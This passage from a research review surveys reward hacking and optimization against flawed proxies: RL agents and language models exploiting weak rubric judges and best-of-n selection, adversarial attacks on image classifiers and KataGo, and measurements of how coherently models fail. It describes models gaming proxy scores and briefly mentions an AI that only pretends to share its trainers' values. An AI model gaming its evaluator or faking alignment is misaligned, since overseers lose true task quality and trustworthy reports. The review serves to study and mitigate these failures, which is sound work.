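More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. The agent controls a car that is joining a highway. Small networks merge, which briefly slows the other cars. Larger networks leave the car stopped on the ramp, which keeps the average speed higher but means that car never finishes its commute. For example, if merging would slow 20 cars to 50 kilometers per hour, and waiting lets 19 of them drive at 60, the average speed rises from 50 to 57 with the stopped car included.

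This is a small case of edge instantiation, and it took very little computing power. In this task, the network that Pan and colleagues trusted to behave acceptably had a single hidden layer of four units. The networks that failed were larger but still far from ideal maximizers. The proxy also wasn't obviously bad in most of the tasks. Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in all but one of the environments they tested for this, even in many cases where pursuing the proxy lowered the true reward.

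Greater capability didn't always do harm. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points, which was the true objective. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined the true objective as the patient's expected costs, though a patient who could afford the insulin might consider it an improvement.

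The sudden drops are hard to predict because tests on smaller networks gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents without measuring the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. A useful detector should rate a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, which random guessing would do half the time. One detector did so 88 percent of the time in the pandemic simulation but only 57 percent of the time in one of the traffic tasks. Every detector they reported fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

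Thresholds have since appeared in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models of different sizes against a flawed evaluator. Visible exploitation appeared only in models that also showed a measurable grasp of what the evaluator would accept and how to exploit it. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from three families, ended training with exploitation rates between 45 and 50 percent.

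*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in simple grid worlds. The models could see one reward, and the researchers also scored them on a hidden safety objective. Leading models, with no training on the task, did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden objective. When the researchers trained models themselves, using larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters, didn't remove the problem.

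### Choosing from more answers

Best-of-$n$ selection lets developers improve a model's answers without retraining it, and cheaper computing lets them compare more answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) examines how many answers they can compare before the selected ones get worse. In one experiment, the researchers made the proxy accurate except among the 5 percent of responses it scored highest, where a higher score meant lower quality. With 50 candidates, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one falls in this group, and best-of-$n$ then selects from it. From about 50 candidates onward, a less aggressive selection method achieved a true reward about 10 percent higher than best-of-$n$.

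That method, soft best-of-$n$, picks at random but favors high scores. It chooses response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the proxy's score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the method turns into ordinary best-of-$n$. The researchers' algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the value of $\lambda$ or $n$ at which further selection stops helping. It needs a sample of true scores to do so, perhaps from a better judge that is too expensive to use for every answer.

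Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that as $n$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the proxy ranks all responses, and the true reward is 0 in the bottom half, 1 from there up to the 99th percentile, 0 from there up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average is then 0.49 for $n=1$, 0.92 for $n=5$, about 0.06 for $n=500$ and 0.95 for $n=30{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without some such assumption, developers who have found one peak can't be sure how the average will change at larger $n$.

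*Whether or Where?* (2026) concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy scores. If true quality falls among them, a large enough $n$ will make the results worse. The $n$ at which this happens depends on how closely the proxy and true quality are correlated. The paper uses half of a task's data to estimate a limit on $n$ and the other half to measure the results of using that limit.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given amount of feedback can support. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chooser knows only the results of $M$ comparisons between responses. If $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the original model is at most

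$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on drift caps the gain when $K$ is small, and the chooser's limited information caps it when $K$ is large. Extra feedback raises this second cap very slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer with $M$ comparisons would need $M^4$ to double it, so one with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and selected from as many as 8,192 responses to each prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, a fit that explained 99.2 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise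 changed about a third of the preference labels.

In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain from optimization can level off without falling. Their proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the available data, so raising the expected score raises the expected true reward by the same amount. This is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction, which works here because the chooser knows how true rewards are distributed. A shortage of feedback alone therefore limits how much optimization can achieve but doesn't make it harmful. The decline seen in experiments must come from reward models that score some unfamiliar responses higher than their data justify.

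### Training for longer against an AI judge

Many questions in medicine and other fields have no answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric-based rewards in medicine and science, with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models from different developers graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training.

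With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the judge's newly given credit all three panel members rejected. In medicine the share rose from 39 to 65 percent, and in science from 63 to 75 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked after 200 steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain but was still higher than at the start.

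Most of the errors were mundane. In about a third of them, the criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit to an answer that had only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. The mix of errors hardly changed during training, so the model produced more of the same errors rather than stranger ones like evaluation-child's blackboard symbols.

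Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved much like the smaller one when trained on medicine with the weak judge. The share of rejected credit again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. Switching to the strong judge made far more difference than increasing the model's size. With the strong judge, the share in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 percent with no upward trend, and the model's HealthBench score was still improving when training ended.

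In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline in science. They trained models of three sizes with a cheap judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. They also tried randomly leaving out some criteria at each step, so that the same shortcut wouldn't earn credit every time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent.

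| Subject and model size | Best score, full rubric | Average over steps 400–600, full rubric | Average over steps 400–600, about half the criteria left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
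| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Leaving out criteria softened the decline in five of the six cases but never prevented it. In every case, stopping at the best score would have worked better. Larger models didn't decline more, and the largest one lost the smallest share of its best score in both subjects.

The results of these experiments depend on what the researchers increase. When they optimize harder for the same flawed score, by comparing more answers or training for longer, performance on the true objective usually gets worse eventually. When they use a larger model, the result depends on the task. This may be because even a small language model can write an answer that meets half of a criterion, so extra ability adds little, while exploits that are harder to find or carry out may require a model of a certain size. If so, one kind of failure could appear suddenly even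 when another follows a smooth trend.

### Delaying or preventing the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training in time. When Gao and colleagues penalized drift from the original model, the effect on the gold score was like that of stopping earlier, and the highest gold score for a given amount of drift didn't improve. Knowing when to stop usually requires a trustworthy score, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible substitute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write them without it. This gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when to stop.

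Developers can also refresh the proxy with new feedback as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would do if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round and the distances $d$ simply added up. After $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning, the gain would be

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

At the distance where a single round reaches its peak, the gain is $\beta d$. Four rounds covering the same total distance would raise it to about $2.4\,\beta d$. The paper doesn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

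Other methods try to discount the least reliable scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the true quality of ordinary best-of-$n$ answers rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while a method that treats doubtful scores pessimistically kept improving. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach during training. A proxy can score a worse-than-average answer as better than average, and training then reinforces the wrong behavior. The method weights each answer by how reliably the proxy places it above or below average. In the experiment, this prevented the fall in true reward and raised it further.

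In reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, a model can learn to exploit a shortcut instead of solving the problem. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, observed that the main directions in which training changes a model's parameters shift much more in runs that end in this exploitation. They therefore restricted updates to directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed the exploitation and preserved more of the model's ability to do the task. However, developers need a clean reference to use this method.

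Softer selection helps less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot controllers that turn images and instructions into movements, with a verifier that scores candidate actions for safety and success. Comparing more candidates made it more likely that the selected action was one the verifier had overrated. With 75 candidates, no single degree of softness was best for both safety and success under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit of softer selection modest.

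The decline therefore depends partly on engineering, which a prediction based on the ideal maximizer would not account for. Better judges, fresh feedback and caution about unfamiliar answers can each change where the peak lies or whether there is one within the range tested. But a method that works for thousands of candidates may still fail for millions, as Turner and Baker's argument about corrected ratings implies.

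### What a gold score leaves out

All of this evidence depends on the stand-in for the true objective. The gold model used by Gao and colleagues was itself a reward model, trained on human preferences. If it shares a mistake with the proxy, such as overrating confident answers, optimization can make the answers worse while both scores rise, and the experiment then understates the decline. The gold model also can't be used to detect a difference between what human raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention an example of this difference, a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

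Mahmoud and colleagues showed that the choice of stand-in can determine whether training appears to succeed. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, their panel preferred the trained model's answers when grading by the rubric. Judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred those of the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

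A stand-in can also mislead in the other direction. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises, but one whose errors change as the model changes could. They therefore also examined the answers, which had become more uniform and template-like, as one would expect if the model had learned shortcuts.

A gold score is also weak evidence of how much harm a failure could do. In most of these experiments, the system can only write text, so the worst outcome is a poor answer. Pan and colleagues' agents could act, but only in simulations with a few controls, where the designers had already listed everything that mattered. Their traffic agent could stop a car, but it could not build more roads or keep its programmers from switching it off.

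## Searching trained networks for inputs that score too high

In most experiments on optimization pressure, a judge scores text that a language model was likely to write. Researchers can also search directly for inputs that a network scores much too high. This shows how large the network's errors can get, which a test on ordinary inputs can't show. Researchers have done such searches extensively with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes, and with programs that play the board game Go.

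### Generating a face and maximizing a face score

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an AI trained on examples of what people value might learn human values closely enough. She is answering Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. He argues that if a designer leaves out one component, such as boredom, the future that scores best on the rest might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, yet networks trained on photographs almost never leave the nose out. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but a network that learns from many examples tends to make smaller errors. Grace also doesn't think the match has to be exact, since people's values differ too. She makes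 an exception for a system that only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its real values could be almost anything.

In reply, Nate Soares granted that an AI can learn what a face is, but said he would take notice once the image a network rates as most face-like looks human.

Both can be right, because generating a typical example and maximizing a score are different operations. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ among photographs of faces, and $s(x)$ the score that a network gives the image for being a face. A generator draws from an approximation of $p$, while Soares has in mind a search over all possible images:

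$$x \sim p(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x s(x).$$

A generator can be excellent even if $s$ is badly wrong about images unlike any real photograph, because the generator doesn't produce them. But the search will end at one of those images if it has the highest score.

A simplified score shows how much difference this can make. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 4/255, a barely visible amount, typically changes the score by about 0.06, because most of the changes cancel out. If each value instead moves up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the changes add up and the score rises by almost 24. A search finds this change immediately, while no realistic number of random samples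 would include it.

Which operation matters depends on how an AI uses what it has learned. In the online discussion of Grace's essay, some objected that face generators don't maximize a face score, so Soares was testing for something they never do. Others answered that people want a model of human values to choose among plans, and an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan needs a score that stays accurate under search. This is the same disagreement over whether trained systems search for the highest score at all. Ege Erdil pointed out that the analogy is also weak because people recognize faces almost perfectly, and so can spot a network's mistakes, but are much worse at recognizing which plans or futures are good.

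### What the highest-scoring images look like

Soares's prediction is correct for ordinary classifiers. Adjusting the pixels of an image to maximize a standard network's score for some class generally produces a grainy version of the original image (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*). For example, a picture of a dog optimized to score as a ship still looks like a dog.

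Developers can train a network to resist such changes. In *adversarial training*, an algorithm looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the network's error $L$ on each training image $x$ with label $y$, and the network then learns from the altered image. Its parameters $\theta$ approach

$$\arg\min_\theta \; E\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes. When Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximized class scores on networks trained this way, they got recognizable and often realistic pictures of the class. Earlier researchers had needed additional constraints to get such pictures from ordinary classifiers. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect in networks made robust by a different method, which adds random noise to the input.

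The classifier used for the most varied of these pictures labeled only 45 percent of images correctly, so the results don't look natural because of high accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a related finding that one can arbitrarily change an ordinary classifier's gradients without affecting its accuracy. A search follows those gradients, so two networks could do equally well on every test image and still lead a search to very different results.

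Even the realistic pictures scored too high on an automatic measure of quality. Santurkar and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is based on how confidently another network classifies the pictures. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But on a second measure, which compares generated pictures with real ones and for which lower is better, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that images optimized against one classifier often get confident predictions from others, which raises their Inception Score.

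Their search was also limited to images within a fixed distance of its starting point, a blurry image with the typical colors and layout of the class. Soares asked about the highest-scoring of all possible images, so the results don't show that it would look natural.

### Whether the errors shrink with scale

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for larger errors in adversarially trained classifiers. Given two classifiers and two classes, such as lion and race car, they looked for an image that one would confidently classify as a lion and the other as a race car. Their search adjusted 130 inputs to the image generator BigGAN, which kept the images more object-like than changing pixels freely would. They made 1,008 images using eight classes and four classifiers, and ten people chose between the two classes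 for each image.

People mostly agreed with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time, while each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 49 to 51 percent of the time. The average for the four had to be close to 50 percent, because the two classifiers behind an image always disagreed and each answer could match only one of them. But a single classifier could have scored much higher. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that sorted images as people do matched people's answers 86 to 88 percent of the time.

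Much of the error was specific to the network under attack. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with an individual participant 67 percent of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Classifiers that were larger, more accurate or more resistant to small changes did no better, although 17 classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

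Other kinds of error do shrink with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on pictures altered with geometric masks, noise, inserted objects and artistic styles. On average, the alterations fooled a model about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in its size, and about 3 points less often for each tenfold increase in its training data. The two effects overlap, since larger models tended to have more data. The best model was still fooled about 10 percent of the time. In a smaller test with ten classes, six people identified over 93 percent of the pictures even under the heaviest masks. But Zimmerli and colleagues used the same alterations for every model and didn't search for each model's own weak points.

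Larger models also tend to do better when researchers search only among small changes to natural images. Of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues attacked, the smallest kept 42 percent accuracy under a standard attack of this kind, and the two largest kept 60 and 62 percent, though the classifiers also differed in how they were trained. Zimmerli and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, accuracy under attack rises with model size and data but levels off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

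Adversarial training corrects errors near natural images, and scale seems to help. As Reznik and colleagues point out, it gives no direct guidance about images further away, where they found that classifiers' labels differed from people's. Their result also bears on the hope that a planner would be safe if it considered only plausible plans. Although the generator restricted the search to images with object-like forms, the search still found large errors.

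Human vision may have similar hidden errors. Reznik and colleagues leave this open because nobody can optimize thousands of images against one person's brain as easily as against a network.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In image recognition, researchers use human judgment as the standard, so a classifier can at best match it. Go programs already play far better than people. Their training also rewards winning, which is exactly what their designers want, so the proxy and the true objective are the same.

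*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see its parameters.

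The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Once the researchers prohibited such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary for 2,223 GPU days, about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary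 still won 72 percent of 50 games while examining only 600.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, and its attack doesn't depend on an obscure sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Attempts at defense

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two others. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other addressed a possible weakness in KataGo's convolutional network,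 which processes the board in small neighborhoods. This might explain why it misjudges large rings, so they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

In every case, new or further-trained adversaries won many games. The table shows their results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
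|---|---|---|
| KataGo without defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo without defense | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

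The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power. The adversary won 81 percent of games when the defended program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

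*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types of network. On 24 of the old adversary's games, this reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, the vision transformer's losses suggest that a new adversary trained against the hybrid might succeed more often.

A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* offers two explanations of KataGo's weakness. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary can always be trained to exploit another one. Later results partly support both explanations. Most of the reliable attacks use some form of the ring, which suggests a limited number of flaws. But training on some rings did not protect the programs from others that look much the same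 to a person. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions.

### What the Go results say about perfect play

Critics of unbounded analysis can cite KataGo as a system that became superhuman without coming close to perfect play everywhere. An analyst who assumed that it would find the best move would be badly wrong about ring positions. KataGo is also a partial counterexample to Arbital's claim that people won't find damaging inconsistencies in an advanced agent, since amateurs easily learn to see a danger that KataGo misses even after training on examples. But it took another program to find this weakness. People had used KataGo since 2019 without exploiting it, as far as Wang and colleagues know. KataGo also can't examine and repair its own network, whereas the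 agents Arbital describes might be able to.

The same results support the worry about imperfect judges. An adversary that plays worse than an amateur found a disastrous error in KataGo's judgment with about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo. A limited search can therefore exploit a network that is excellent on average. This fits Turner's doubt that anyone will train a secure grader.

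### Outside attacks and an agent's own planning

In both image recognition and Go, researchers ran a search against a network from outside it. The closest parallel in AI training is a language model trained to score well with a separate reward model, because the training acts as a search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. The parallel is less certain for an agent that plans with its own learned values.

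More search makes KataGo play better in ordinary games, even though it chooses moves by looking for positions that its network rates highly, and so might be expected to keep finding ones that the network overrates. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find exploits that are easy to discover, and that training then protects the program against them. If KataGo's search leads it into an overrated position during self-play, it will tend to lose, and training will lower the network's estimate. This process rarely corrects errors that only an unusual opponent would exploit.

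A planner in the real world would have this protection only where it received reliable feedback on the results of its plans. The rules of Go determine the correct result of every game, but nobody has a comparable rule for judging whether a plan served human values. Feedback may also come too late if a single bad plan does great damage. Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid plans that would fool it, but experiments on KataGo can't test that claim because KataGo doesn't reason about its own blind spots.

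The image experiments have a different limitation. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, so at least one classifier had to be wrong about each image. A planner would instead search for plans that score highly under its values, which would cause problems only if those plans were also the ones scored incorrectly.

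## Measuring whether more capable models fail more consistently

An argmax agent with a faulty score makes the same mistake every time, because the same plan always scores highest. If greater capability makes trained systems more like this agent, their failures should look increasingly like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Researchers have tested this on language models, mostly by giving a model the same task many times and checking whether it fails in the same way.

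### A survey of minds and organizations

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted that smarter systems would be more consistent, partly because people are so inconsistent. His "hot mess theory" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he recruited 14 researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them made a list of 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five researchers, including one of those four, ranked the list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one could explain an entity's behavior as the pursuit of a single fixed goal.

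Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have understood coherence the same way. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and notes that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions.

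Readers raised similar doubts in the replies to his post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One wrote that an oak tree in a box won't pull a lever to get water, yet people find it coherent because its behavior is easy to describe. The same reader thought the choice of organizations was misleading. An institution can become well known by being intelligent or by being well coordinated, and few with neither quality are listed. Among well-known institutions, the two qualities can therefore seem to conflict even if they are unrelated in general.

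Another reader objected that an agent can do great harm without being coherent. People kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain, although an amoeba pursues its few goals more consistently than a person does. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this by suggesting that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent that applies 30 percent of its capability coherently is then still more than three times as effective as one that applies 90 percent, if it has ten times the capability. One reply added that training and markets select for effectiveness in this sense, not for intelligence alone. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

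### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced most of these judgments with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times, with different random seeds and sometimes with different worked examples in the prompt. They then split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

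Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is the *error incoherence*:

$$\text{Error incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i},$$

where the sums run over all the questions. A value of 0 means that the model gives the same answer on every run, so that all of its errors repeat.

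One of the paper's measures, the Brier score, turns each answer to a multiple-choice question into a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, so every wrong answer has an error of 2. If a question has four options and A is correct, a model that chooses A 40 percent of the time and each other option 20 percent of the time has an average error of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. Its average answer is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, so the squared bias is $0.6^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.48$ and the remaining 0.72 is variance.

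| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model makes the same mistake whenever it errs, yet it has the highest error incoherence. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability $p$ and is otherwise right, its error incoherence on that question is $1-p$. A model that took one particular harmful action in 1 percent of runs and acted correctly in the rest would score 99 percent. The measure therefore depends on both how often a model fails and how much its failures differ.

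### Longer reasoning

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge from GPQA and MMLU. In SWE-bench, they repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed. The researchers also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

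Across these tasks, error incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers chose because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. A commenter on RobertM's critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called the result obvious. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, and that nobody expects a model's aims to get worse as a task gets harder.

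To reduce the influence of difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence and nearly the same accuracy. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result, but the question itself still might. A short argument might make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments could support several. The answers from longer runs would then vary more even if the extra reasoning didn't make the model less coherent.

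Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So the correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent errors doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Long reasoning may instead be a sign that a run has gone badly.

Averaging several answers reduced error incoherence much more. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.0225 and the error incoherence from 60 percent to about 4 percent. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because the system can't undo its actions and try again. They expect variance to build up over a long series of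 actions unless something corrects it.

How quickly the risk of failure grows with task length depends on how reliable each step is. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of its steps completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A task that is too long for today's model to complete reliably may therefore be easy for its successor.

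### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer takes steps of fixed length down a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

whose lowest point is $b$. The matrix $A$ makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The researchers recorded 20,000 descents and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step, written out as digits. Each network then made its own descents of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. It calculated every step from the position it had already reached, so its errors could accumulate.

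Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM replied that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a wrong aim. The small networks lost the path and stalled, but nothing suggests they were heading for some other goal. Because the training data contained only one objective, the experiment can't show whether a network that could acquire a wrong goal would correct it before becoming good at pursuing it.

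The variance in this experiment also differs from the variance in the language-model tests. The networks always wrote the digit to which they assigned the highest probability, so their endpoints differed only because their starting points did. If a network always stopped slightly short of the lowest point, on the side it came from, its endpoints would surround that point. The measure would then count nearly all of its error as variance, even though it failed in the same way every time.

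A co-author defended using such small systems by arguing that trends in them often continue in much larger models. He expected these measurements to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. That is a good reason to measure, but the trend has to be in the quantity people are worried about. They are worried about systems that pursue a wrong goal, and a network that gets lost isn't pursuing one.

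### Model size

For the main test of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as size increased, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 models followed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama3 models' errors on the hardest questions did not become less consistent with size.

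The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM thought this was misleading, because for Gemma3 on MMLU error incoherence fell in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. He thought the increases for Qwen3 were noise. Another setting where the paper reports a rise is Sohl-Dickstein's survey, which measured people's opinions rather than models' errors. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model size and incoherence inconsistent, and now claim only that larger models don't reliably make more coherent errors.

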